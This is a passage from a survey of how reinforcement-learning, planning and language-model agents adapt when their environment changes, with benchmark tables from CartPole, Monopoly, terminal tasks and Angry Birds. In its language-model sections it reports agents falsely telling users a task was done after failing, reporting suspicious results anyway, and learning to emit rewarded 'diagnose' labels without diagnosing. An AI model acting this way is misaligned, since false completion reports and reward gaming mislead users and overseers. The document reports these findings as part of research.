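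The example also shows a weakness, since the car stopped accelerating everywhere after a single failure, even on an empty road. New cells also exclude the network's own choice from their candidates, so NAPPING cannot directly restore an action it wrongly replaced.

Xue (2024), in *Advancing AI Capabilities for Dynamic Physical Environments*, revised the method. Successful actions now add centres too, which protects the regions where the old policy still works. An open principle can choose any action, and it avoids those that did badly in similar states. For each action $a$, it adds up the regret from the nearest recorded attempts, divided by their distance from the current state:

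$$W(a) = \sum_{j:\, a_j = a} \frac{\text{regret}_j}{\lVert z - z_j \rVert}$$

It then picks the action with the lowest total. If accelerating failed at a distance of 0.5, braking at 1 and coasting at 4, each with a regret of 1, the totals are 2, 1 and 0.25, so the car coasts. Principles that are still open at the end of training revert to the network's original action.

Because the network never changes, deleting the list of principles restores the old policy exactly. This makes a false alarm easier to undo than in an online agent.

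### How NAPPING performed

Xue and colleagues compared NAPPING with three versions of the same trained agents in CartPole, MountainCar and CrossRoad, using trials of 40 normal and 40 novel episodes. One version was frozen, one updated the whole network online, and one fine-tuned only the last layer. Fine-tuning is the closest comparison because, like NAPPING, it keeps the internal representation fixed.

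The agents started adapting when their average reward over five episodes crossed a set limit. This detector was off until five novel episodes had passed, so it could not raise a false alarm. The Angry Birds agents were told when the change occurred.

| Environment | What changed | Trials | Result with NAPPING |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Pole length, gravity, two masses and pushing force | 5,000 per agent | With PPO, median reward back to the maximum of 200 in under ten episodes |
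| MountainCar | Engine force and gravity | 2,000 per agent | Failed tasks down 59.4% for a weak PPO agent and 71.45% for DQN |
| CrossRoad | Speed, direction and order of the cars | 900 per agent | About half of the novel tasks solved |
| Angry Birds | Seven changes from a 2022 competition | 40 per change | Pass rate up from below 40% to about 80% |

In CartPole, none of the frozen, online or fine-tuned agents showed any recovery. The test sampled each physical property evenly between a tenth of normal and ten times normal. About nine in ten values in that range are above normal, so heavy poles and strong gravity were far more common than light poles and weak gravity. NAPPING failed when the pole was very short, the push very weak or gravity very strong, and some of those tasks may have been impossible.

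CartPole also has only two actions, so when one fails, NAPPING has only one alternative to try. This probably explains much of its speed there.

The MountainCar percentages show how NAPPING did against the frozen agents, not the online ones. They are also relative, so a drop of 71.45 per cent could mean that failures fell from 50 per cent of tasks to 14, or from 5 per cent to 1.4. A more robust frozen policy can do as well as an adapted one. A second, stronger PPO agent solved most of the changed tasks while frozen, and DQN with NAPPING only matched it.

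In CrossRoad, a player has to cross eight lanes of traffic while seeing only the neighbouring squares. The other versions learned nothing useful within the trial. Even with NAPPING, the results depended on the starting network. DQN adapted much faster to cars with new speeds, while PPO did better when the cars became very slow.

In Angry Birds, the NAPPING agents faced a harder comparison, with HYDRA and OpenMIND, two planning agents built for novelty. The changes came from a competition that OpenMIND had won. OpenMIND's pass rate was above 80 per cent before the change and above 40 per cent after it. The NAPPING agents started slightly above 90 per cent and ended at about 80. HYDRA did about as well as another agent, CIMARRON, before the change, but lost more afterwards. OpenMIND still had the best final pass rate on two of the seven changes, a taller slingshot and a green object that resembled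 a pig.

This part of the study had no frozen or online versions of the same networks, so it can't separate NAPPING's contribution from that of the underlying networks. NovPhy, which calls these agents DQN Adapt and Relational Adapt, includes both versions.

### How much the scoring rule contributes

NAPPING has an advantage over the online agents because its developers wrote a separate scoring rule for each game. According to Xue, an action in CartPole fails if it makes the pole rotate faster. In CrossRoad, an action is good if it brings the player closer to the far side. In MountainCar, where a weak engine has to rock the car back and forth to build up speed, an action is good if it pushes the car in the direction it is already moving.

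The MountainCar rule nearly solves the task by itself. A car that always pushes in its direction of travel gains energy at every step and will usually reach the top without a neural network. The experiment did not include a heuristic agent that followed only this rule, so some of the 71.45 per cent drop in failures could be due to the rule instead of the method for applying it.

The online agents learned from much less informative feedback than NAPPING. CartPole gives them 1 point for every step until the episode ends, so they must work out which push caused the fall, whereas NAPPING immediately gets a score for each push. A fairer test would add that score to the online agents' reward.

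### Were 40 episodes too few for online learning?

One objection is that gradient learning can't succeed in 40 episodes. The Angry Birds networks trained for 20,000 episodes before the change, and the 40 novel tasks equal 0.2 per cent of that training. In CartPole, 35 episodes, or at most 7,000 steps, remained once the detector was on. PPO needed between 300,000 and 2.25 million steps to recover from the swapped keys, depending on the set-up.

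Xue examined one longer-pole version of CartPole without the 40-episode limit. An online DQN agent reached the maximum average reward after 165 episodes, while NAPPING reached it after 20. By episode 200, the online agent's choices across the internal space closely resembled NAPPING's at episode 20. During the first 24 episodes, the online agent had shifted strongly towards pushing right and then towards pushing left, whereas NAPPING had changed its choices in only a small part of the space.

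The objection is partly right, because online learning does work in this case. The flat curves from the 5,000 trials show only that it doesn't work within 40 episodes. But NAPPING was about eight times faster, which is an advantage if failures have serious consequences. The case study covers one pole length and one pair of agents, which is too little to tell how large the gap usually is. Continuing each trial until the online agent recovers and reporting both recovery times would be more informative.

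### What NAPPING can't repair

The scoring rule can become wrong when the environment changes. In one of the Angry Birds changes, the player also has to destroy a new object, a bone. The NAPPING agents recovered from the other six changes but not from this one. Xue and colleagues explain that the agents needed to recognize the bone as another type of pig. The score counted only pigs, so a shot that hit the bone and no pig would have counted as a failure.

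NAPPING also scores each action by its immediate result. Suppose that in the grid with swapped keys, the score measures progress towards the green square. Using the yellow key at the door achieves nothing, so NAPPING looks for an alternative. The right one is to go back for the blue key, but the first step back takes the agent away from the square and scores badly. NAPPING would therefore reject the right action, even though it had correctly identified where the policy needed to change. Xue and colleagues suggest updating the scores with the reward from whole episodes, which would give credit for such detours but would probably take longer.

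The search needs a limited list of actions, which a robot arm that can apply any force to each joint does not have. In Angry Birds, the researchers created such a list by reducing each shot to a target object, a high or low trajectory and one of seven offsets, always at full strength. With ten objects, this gives 140 possible shots.

NAPPING also has difficulty with chance, because Xue assumes a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. If the blue key jammed on its first use, NAPPING might discard the correct action. It would also struggle with a change the network can't sense, such as Xue's example of a moving block that can hit the cart but doesn't appear in the agent's observations. Both the failures and the cells would then look random.

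### Repairing a world model

An agent that learns how the world works after a change can plan a detour that NAPPING would reject. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* describes WorldCloner, which combines a PPO policy with the symbolic rules explained earlier. WorldCloner stops learning once both the policy and the rules have settled. It starts learning again if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if predictions fail on more than two consecutive visits to the same state.

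In the grid with swapped keys, the rule for the yellow key applies only to a single position in front of the door. Excluding the failed case leaves nowhere for the rule to apply, so WorldCloner deletes it and adds a new rule that using the yellow key has no effect. Imagined practice with the corrected rules then leads the policy to explore. When the agent eventually tries the blue key, WorldCloner can create a rule for it from one success, and imagined practice can then include the route beyond the door.

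WorldCloner's policy therefore adapts much more slowly than its model. A rule in the model can change after a single observation, but the policy took almost a million steps to recover from the key swap. In some runs it found the new solution early but did not settle on it. Raising the share of imagined practice above 40 per cent did not help, because the policy then failed to recover fully.

Even a correct rule may be of little use if the agent discovers it late. When lava became safe, WorldCloner and PPO both needed more than 25,000 steps to react, because their old route still worked.

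When an agent repairs a neural world model, more accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to better plans. To separate the two, *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) compares a frozen model, a model that updates only to improve its predictions, and a model whose updates take the planning task into account. The tasks involve pushing objects, reaching and navigation, and the changes include an object's shape and mass. The researchers chose the severity of each change by testing only the frozen model, which prevented them from picking levels that suited their own method. Other evaluators could usefully copy both the three-way comparison and this way of choosing severity.

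### Repairing a planner's model

A planner doesn't have to retrain a policy when its model changes. Once it has a rule that the blue key opens the door, it can produce a new plan at the next step. But someone usually has to write the original model. Many planners use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by the conditions it requires and the effects it has.

HYDRA uses PDDL+, an extension of PDDL that can also describe continuous processes such as a bird's flight. In Angry Birds, HYDRA receives a list of objects and their positions and adds background knowledge such as the mass of each bird. *Heuristic Search For Physics-Based Problems* (2023) describes how it then plans a shot that should kill at least one pig, fires, and observes the result before planning again.

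When events no longer match its predictions, HYDRA searches through possible changes to its model. If every bird started landing short, for instance, it might try higher values for gravity until the predicted flights matched the real ones. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* reports using the same framework for Angry Birds, a version of CartPole with more dimensions, and a crafting task in Minecraft. The search can be fast when the change corresponds to a quantity in the model, but it takes much longer when the model contains nothing like the new object or force.

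OpenMIND also plans and revises its model, but it can change its goals too. This might help with the bone, where the old goal of killing every pig is no longer enough.

When a step in its plan fails, RAPid-Learn sets up a small reinforcement-learning problem whose goal is to reach any state from which the plan can continue, without trying to explain the failure. That could be the state the failed step should have produced or one further along in the plan. In the grid, the agent would practise opening the door by any means and then use the planner again to walk to the goal.

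Goel and colleagues compared it with a PPO agent that had trained on the whole crafting task for 4 million steps and continued training after the change. RAPid-Learn used PPO as well, but only for the failed step. The average number of steps to adapt, over ten runs, was:

| Change | RAPid-Learn | PPO alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | 68,160 | 114,240 |
| The trader works only at a distance | 96,480 | 350,880 |
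| Fences surround the trees | 66,400 | 701,760 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 252,000 | 127,200 |

Goel and colleagues write that the hybrid agents adapted faster on every change, but their own results show that these agents adapted more slowly to the burning table. To put out the fire, the agent has to find a water bucket, collect it and use it before the plan can continue. Having to learn a long sequence of new actions may remove much of the benefit of learning only one step of the plan. Even the fastest agents in the results table needed tens of thousands of time steps to adapt, which would be too slow for most robots.

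NAPPING also requires continuous practice and a set of separate, named actions. *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024) extends the combination of planning and reinforcement learning to continuous actions, where NAPPING's list of candidates would not work. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) describes agents that discover new operators (the actions available to a planner) and learn policies to carry them out. In *Coltrane* (2025), Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues aim to identify a change from the first few observations after it occurs and to plan with that knowledge immediately.

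More recently, *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes a robot that begins with an incomplete model and tests its own guesses about what is missing. If it can't reach its goal with that model, it proposes missing facts, such as where an object might be or what an action might do. It treats these guesses as uncertain and looks for a plan that makes progress while checking them. A vision–language model, which interprets images and text together, confirms or rejects each guess, and the robot replans if necessary.

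For the swapped keys, this would mean that the robot guesses that the blue key opens the door and fetches it, instead of waiting to pick it up by chance. The robot would first have to notice that its rule for the yellow key is wrong. It would have no reason to guess that lava had become safe, because it could still reach the goal without knowing this.

### Estimating hidden conditions

Another way to prepare an agent for change is to train it to recognize the conditions it is in. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a method for legged robots, trains a walking policy in simulations with different loads, friction, terrain and motor strength, and gives the policy a summary of the true conditions. A second network then learns to estimate this summary from the robot's recent movements and commands. If a real robot picks up a heavy load, its legs respond differently to the same commands, so the estimate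 changes and the policy adjusts the robot's steps. This can happen within a fraction of a second because no weights have to change.

The estimate can describe only the kinds of variation that occurred in training, so simulations that varied only friction would not prepare an agent for a changed lock. Xue and colleagues therefore say that RMA handles "known unknowns", while NAPPING requires no assumption about the kind of change. Their description of NAPPING is true of its network, but its scoring rule depends on success looking the same as it did before the change.

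Meta-learning also relies on varied training, but it prepares the agent to learn rather than to recognize. The agent trains on many separate tasks to find starting weights or settings from which it can learn a similar task quickly. Evaluators comparing such an agent with NAPPING should train both on the same environments or report that one had more varied experience.

### Independent tests in Monopoly

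Most of the results above come from tests that the agents' own developers ran. The Monopoly evaluations in SAIL-ON are stronger evidence, because a separate team designed the changes, kept them secret and ran the games.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues entered a planner that looks only one action ahead, since dice and opponents make longer plans unreliable. It values the resulting state $s$ as

$$V(s) = M_{\text{assets}} + R_{\text{short}} + R_{\text{long}} + M_{\text{monopoly}}$$

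The first term is the value of the properties the agent owns. The second is the rent it expects to receive minus the rent it expects to pay over five turns, and the third is the same difference over five laps of the board. The last is the rent it could charge for its most promising colour group, halved once for each property in the group that it doesn't own. A group with a potential rent of $1,000 is worth $500 if one property is missing and $250 if two are.

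The agent adapts by updating the numbers in this formula. If the rents change, it reads the new ones from the game. If the dice are biased, it revises its estimate of how often each number comes up. If a colour group shrinks from three properties to two, an agent that owns one of the two needs only one more to complete the group, so the group becomes more valuable to it.

Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents, with one change introduced along the way. "Class" changes add new kinds of property or action, "attribute" changes alter values such as rents, and "representation" changes rearrange the board or the colour groups. The results for some of them were:

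| Change | Detected correctly: planner / best competitor | Games won: planner / best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 76.5% / 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 40% / 20% | 71.1% / 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 46.7% / 20% | 64.9% / 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48% / 24% | 28.9% / 43.2% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% / 20% | 61.5% / 46.2% |
| Representation, hard | 32% / 20% | 81.6% / 67.7% |

The planner had the highest win rate in eight of the nine groups of changes. The exception was the hard class changes, where it won 28.9 per cent of games and a competitor won 43.2 per cent. The reason may be that its formula can include new rents and new odds but not a new kind of property or action. This is a guess, because the details of the changes were secret. Poor detection doesn't explain the result, because the planner detected twice as many of those changes as any other team's agent.

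The planner detected only about a third of the hard representation changes, but it won more often with them than in the normal game. Some of these changes may have made the game easier for it, or its formula may have used the new board positions without needing the planner to detect the change.

Thai and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later built an agent that also works out what has changed. Suppose a player with $500 pays a fine to leave jail. The fine is usually $50, so the agent expects $450 to remain, but it observes $477. Its reasoning program then tries every fine from $1 to $500 and keeps those that would leave $477. Only $23 does, so the agent updates its model with the new fine and uses it to simulate future moves.

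In the independent evaluation, this agent won between about 74 and 99 per cent of its games after the change, depending on the change's type and difficulty. Its win rate fell by at most about 7 percentage points for any group of changes. The logic program was too slow for those games, so the team replaced it with ordinary code. The scores therefore support the overall design more than the reasoning method.

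Thai and colleagues also ran their planner with and without the component that handles novelty, which is the most direct way to measure what such a component adds. Their own tests gave these win rates:

| Type of change | With the component | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 83.2% | 76.4% |
| Relation | 81.9% | 68.5% |
| Interaction | 89.6% | 72.5% |

The component added between 7 and 17 percentage points, but the planner already won more than two thirds of its games without it.

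## Language-model agents that adapt within a task

Language-model agents can often change their approach when something stops working, even though they have no built-in repair component. The model reads the task, writes a command, reads the output and writes the next command. All of this text stays in the context window, the text the model can read at once, so each command can depend on everything that has happened in the task so far.

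The four kinds of agent therefore overlap here. The model's weights don't change during the task, so it is a frozen agent. A frozen agent repeats a failed action when its input looks the same as before, but this agent's input now includes the failure. In the grid, it could read that the yellow key didn't work and try the blue one next. Its developers' instructions resemble a heuristic agent's rules, and if it saves notes between tasks, it also resembles an adaptive agent. An evaluator should state what the agent keeps from one task to the next. An agent that keeps nothing has to adapt from scratch in every task.

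### What one hidden change costs

Singh and colleagues tested seven models this way on the pairs of original and changed terminal tasks that AGNI had produced. The pairs came from three collections: 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each model attempted every task five times, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The success rates, in per cent, fell as follows:

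| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
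| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Success on the original tasks was a poor guide to success after the change, and agents that are about equally good at familiar tasks can differ considerably afterward. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored 2 points above Kimi-2.6 before the change and 13 points below it afterward. The initial lead is small enough to be chance, but a 2-point lead also became a 15-point deficit on Terminal-Bench 2. The ranking of GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also reversed on Endless Terminals, but not on the other two collections.

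Some of these differences may come from reasoning effort, a setting in many models that controls how much reasoning they write out before they act. The main comparison used high effort for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Grok-4.20. Raising the effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and scored about 4 points lower at high effort. Reasoning effort can't explain all the differences, though, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash did well without any reasoning.

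GPT-5.5's results are the hardest to interpret because AGNI used it to build the changes. AGNI targeted assumptions in GPT-5.5's solutions, which may have put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, but also discarded the tasks GPT-5.5 couldn't solve, which helped it. Comparisons among the other six models avoid the bias from discarding tasks and most of the bias from targeting assumptions.

Losses were smaller in *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which applied 11 kinds of realistic edit to 123 servers that provide tools to language models. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4 per cent. AGNI should produce larger losses because it keeps only changes that break the reference solution.

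### Noticing a change and diagnosing it

In the disclosed condition, where the instruction described the change, agents recovered most of the performance they had lost. This doesn't show why they failed to identify the change without that description, since they could have missed the evidence or misunderstood it.

Singh and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 label every turn of the undisclosed runs. An agent "recognized" a change if it treated some result as unexpected, "diagnosed" it if it identified the cause well enough to respond, and "revised" its strategy if a new method got past the obstacle. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change about equally often, in 80.6 and 80.0 per cent of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5 per cent of runs, compared with 55.3 per cent for Grok-4.20, and revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent, compared with 47.1 per cent.

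Grok-4.20 repeated something that had already failed at least once in 40.7 per cent of runs, compared with 9.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. Of Grok-4.20's retries, 45 per cent were immediately followed by another retry.

One task was to archive two log files without folder names in front of their file names. AGNI changed a setting so that the archiving program added "raw/" to each name. GPT-5.4-mini saw the wrong names in two runs. In one, the agent suspected the setting, cleared it, checked the new archive and finished the task. In the other, it repeated the same command and gave up. Stronger models made similar mistakes. When AGNI changed the encoding of some log files, GPT-5.5 noted in one run that its counts of zero looked suspicious, but repeated the search and reported the zeros anyway.

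Revisions succeeded more often after a diagnosis. Grok-4.20 solved 64 per cent of the tasks in which it diagnosed the change before revising, and 20 per cent of those in which it revised without a diagnosis. This is only a correlation, because changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to overcome. The labels are also imperfect, because GPT-5.5 judged its own runs as well as those of the other models, and could credit a diagnosis only if there was visible evidence of one. Grok-4.20 ran without written reasoning, so some of its diagnoses may not have been visible. Missed diagnoses wouldn't explain its low rate of revision, however, because revision required a method that worked.

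The same gap appears when the unexpected information is helpful. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026), agents came across ready-made solutions in 79 to 81 per cent of Terminal-Bench runs but used them in only 37 to 50 per cent. Some agents may have treated using them as cheating, so this is weaker evidence of a failure to adapt than AGNI's results.

Agents that can collect more evidence don't necessarily recover fully after a change. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), eight models had to learn a hidden rule for choosing among four actions, and could test invented cases before each batch of real ones. Partway through, the benchmark replaced one factor in the rule and reversed the effect of another. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, the six models that had learned something lost an average of 26.9 points immediately and finished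 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tested more cases than Gemini 3.8 Flash (113 versus 88) but identified less of the change and scored 14 points lower. Requiring the agents to run more tests lowered the average score by 2 points. As with AGNI, performance depended more on working out what had changed than on how much evidence the agent had.

### When experience makes an agent worse

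AGNI's agents start every task without memory of earlier ones, so their wrong assumptions come from training. An agent that remembers earlier tasks can also be misled by what worked in them. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated calendar, task list and mail service. After each agent completed one task, some detail of the service changed without notice. For example, the calendar renamed the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests", or the task list made 4 the highest priority instead of 1. The service still accepted requests in the old form, so the agent received no error message.

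Some of the tests used documentation that didn't explain what the numbers meant. In these tests, agents with no experience of the service succeeded in 63 per cent of tasks, and agents with up-to-date experience succeeded in all of them. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 23 per cent, and in 92 per cent of their failures they told the user the task was done.

The main cause seems to be that experienced agents stopped checking the documentation. When the meaning of a number had changed and the documentation explained the change, 70 per cent of inexperienced agents looked it up before acting. At most 6 per cent of experienced agents looked anything up, whether or not their experience was still valid. Success after the change fell with more experience, from 46 per cent with one earlier task to 26 per cent with ten. The number of normal tasks before a change can therefore affect how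 well such an agent adapts, so evaluators should report results separately for short and long normal phases.

Telling agents that the service had been updated raised success only from 46 to 50 per cent. Recovery was large in AGNI's disclosed condition, but there the agents were told exactly what had changed. An alarm from a separate novelty detector would be more like the first, vaguer notice, so it might help these agents very little.

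Asking agents to read back the stored result after each change they made worked much better. It raised success from 46 to 91 per cent with complete documentation and from 23 to 69 per cent with incomplete documentation, but more than doubled the number of calls to the model. Xu and colleagues used small artificial services and six models, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

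Saved notes have a similar problem. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, with 26 unannounced changes. Keeping notes raised Gemini 4 Argon's overall average score from 25.9 to 81.1 out of 100, but the same agent averaged only 50.4 on the first task after a change. No model had recorded more than 37.6 per cent of the necessary updates by the end of that task.

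Huang and colleagues also tracked notes that had been correct before a change. Over the next four tasks, the share of outdated information that agents had replaced rose from 21 to 65 per cent, while 88 to 91 per cent of the still-valid information remained correct. An online network can lose useful skills when it updates, whereas these agents kept most of their valid information but were slow to replace what was outdated.

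### Success without an efficient repair

Some recent agents cope well with changed tools. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave 28 tools meaningless names and reassigned a quarter of the names between tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 still completed all 20 of its five-task episodes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 18.

They did it mostly by searching, and Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 116 actions per episode to 194 when the names moved. A method that needs fewer calls is to see which tool a name now runs, then try that tool's old name next. Each change moved seven names in a single cycle, so an agent that already knew every tool could find a missing one this way with six extra calls, compared with an average of 14 for a random search. Neither model used this method consistently, but it wouldn't always have worked, because neither had identified all 28 tools before the first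 change.

The search became a serious problem when Toh and colleagues added random failures and tightly limited the number of actions. Claude Sonnet 5 then completed no episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed four. An evaluator who records only success with a generous action budget would miss this difference.

An agent can also succeed by never committing to one tool. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three interchangeable groups of tools and changed which group was reliable without telling them. After a first shift to a group that had never been reliable, GPT-5.5 completed 87 per cent of turns, often by calling the reliable group along with one or both of the others. This is closer to robustness than to adaptation, and it requires extra calls.

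Ye then added an instruction to reuse the last tool that worked and to switch after a failure. Accuracy was the probability that, if one call were chosen at random after each shift, all the chosen calls would go to the reliable group. It rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5, but only from 0.13 to 0.15 for MiMo-V2.5. Because a single written rule can greatly change one model's result and barely affect another's, evaluators should publish the full instructions and use the same ones for every model.

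### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also tried to train agents to adapt. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained it on 8,000 tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that favours attempts scoring above the average for the same task. In some versions, AGNI had changed half of the training tasks. They also tested ECHO, which adds practice in predicting the terminal's output. The evaluation tasks came from Endless Terminals and did not appear in training:

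| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| GRPO, no changed tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| ECHO, no changed tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
| GRPO, half changed, no task in both forms | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| GRPO, half changed, every task in both forms | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |

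Ordinary training widened the gap in points between success on original and changed tasks, partly because the untrained model had little success to lose. With GRPO, the share of success lost on changed tasks stayed at 80 per cent, so the agent became more capable but no better or worse at adapting in relative terms. Including changed tasks in training reduced that share to about half and barely affected success on the original tasks. ECHO reached nearly the same success on changed tasks without training on any, which suggests that better general training can also help.

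Training the agent to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying further raised its success on changed tasks, from 29.5 to 37.9 per cent. Rewarding the labelled behaviour directly was less useful. One reward applied when the agent followed a failure with a "diagnose" or "revise" label and then tried a new fix. The agent then used those labels after 88 per cent of failures, up from 32 per cent, but more of its commands failed and its success on changed tasks dropped to 25.1 per cent. It had apparently learned to produce the rewarded behaviour without diagnosing problems any better.

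The type of training may also matter. In a worked example from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a model trained to imitate demonstrations tended to keep calling old tools after a change, while one trained by reinforcement learning sometimes switched to the new ones.

It is hard to tell how far the gains from AGNI's training would extend, because the same system generated the changes for training and evaluation, and the agent may have learned what those changes tend to look like. On TB-Lite, whose original tasks came from another source, success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent. AGNI also makes one change at a time in fairly short tasks, and Singh and colleagues caution that their results don't establish reliable adaptation to several changes, very long tasks or open-ended use. Evaluators comparing such an agent with others should test it on changes from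 a different generator, or at least report that it was trained on changes from the same one.

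## A full comparison: eleven agents and 47 people in Angry Birds

NovPhy, released by Gamage and colleagues in 2023, tested heuristic, frozen, online and adaptive agents as separate groups under the same changes, although language-model agents can combine features of several kinds. A journal version followed in 2024, and a conference reprinted the abstract in 2025 with the same findings. No other group appears to have repeated the full comparison. The agents are several years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the study's design and flaws are still useful to anyone planning a similar test.

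### The game and the trials

In Angry Birds, the player launches birds from a slingshot and passes a level by destroying every pig with the birds supplied. Blocks of wood, stone and ice often stand in the way, as do fixed platforms. NovPhy's normal levels also have an upward air current.

An agent can request a screenshot or a list of the objects with their outlines and colours, but it can't see their mass or friction. It acts by choosing the point from which to release the bird. NovPhy supplies a trajectory planner, a program that calculates this point for any target the agent chooses. The planner's calculations are based on the normal game, and this greatly affected the results.

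For each of the 40 combinations of change and scenario, a generator produced 350 tasks from each hand-built normal and novel level by moving the objects and adding distracting ones. Each agent played 40 trials per combination, for a total of 1,600 trials and 64,000 novel tasks.

The 47 people were aged 20 to 35, and none was an experienced player. Each played ten trials in about half an hour, and each trial had one to four normal tasks followed by four novel ones. Roughly 12 people therefore played each combination.

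### The agents

Three agents follow written rules and came from an annual competition for Angry Birds programs. Datalab chooses among six strategies, such as destroying structures or shooting at round blocks. Eagle's Wing chooses among five, including shooting at unprotected pigs. Both are former champions, according to Xue. Pig Shooter picks a pig and a trajectory at random.

Six more agents are versions of two trained networks, a DQN and Relational, which is a DQN with an extra module for relationships between objects. Each network has a frozen version, an online version and an adaptive version that uses NAPPING.

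Naive Adapt and the random agent need no training. Once Naive Adapt finds a combination of target, trajectory and delay that passes a changed level, it reuses that combination until it stops working. The random agent picks its release points by chance, without using the planner.

### Performance after the change

The table shows AP, measured over the last 20 novel tasks for the agents and the last two for people. Each entry is an average over the five scenarios, and the final column averages across the eight changes.

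| Player | New colour | Fan | Stronger air current | Magnetic blocks | Slingshot moved | Gravity inverted | Air current reversed | Storm | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| DQN, frozen | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| DQN, online | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
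| DQN, adaptive | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Relational, frozen | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Relational, online | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Relational, adaptive | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Naive Adapt | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
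| Datalab | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Eagle's Wing | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Pig Shooter | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

On average, people did best by a wide margin. For both networks, the adaptive version beat the online one, which slightly beat the frozen one. This ranking was less consistent across the individual changes.

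Every agent scored zero when the slingshot moved to the other side, although this was the easiest change for people. Gamage and colleagues attribute the failure to the trajectory planner. The adaptive agents can try a different target, but the planner still calculates the release point as if the slingshot were on the left or gravity pulled down. Learning about targets can't help if no target leads to a working shot. The random agent did best under inverted gravity, with a score of 0.03, perhaps because it doesn't use the planner. These two columns are therefore weak evidence of how well NAPPING adapts. They also show that an agent's set of actions may not contain a solution even when people can pass the task.

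The new colour causes the opposite problem. It hardly changed what the agents had to do, so even the frozen networks passed more than half of the tasks that used it. These tasks account for over half of the frozen DQN's mean score.

### Where the kinds of agent differed

The fan, the magnetic blocks and the two changes to the air current separate the agents best. The published scores also show how performance changed over the course of these novel tasks. Since AUS covers all 40 tasks and AP the last 20, the pass rate over the first 20 is $2 \times \mathrm{AUS} - \mathrm{AP}$. Averaged over the four changes, the pass rates are:

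| Player | First half of novel tasks | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| People (two tasks in each half) | 50% | 78% |
| DQN, frozen | 9% | 8% |
| DQN, online | 16% | 17% |
| DQN, adaptive | 48% | 62% |
| Relational, frozen | 6% | 6% |
| Relational, online | 12% | 14% |
| Relational, adaptive | 48% | 64% |
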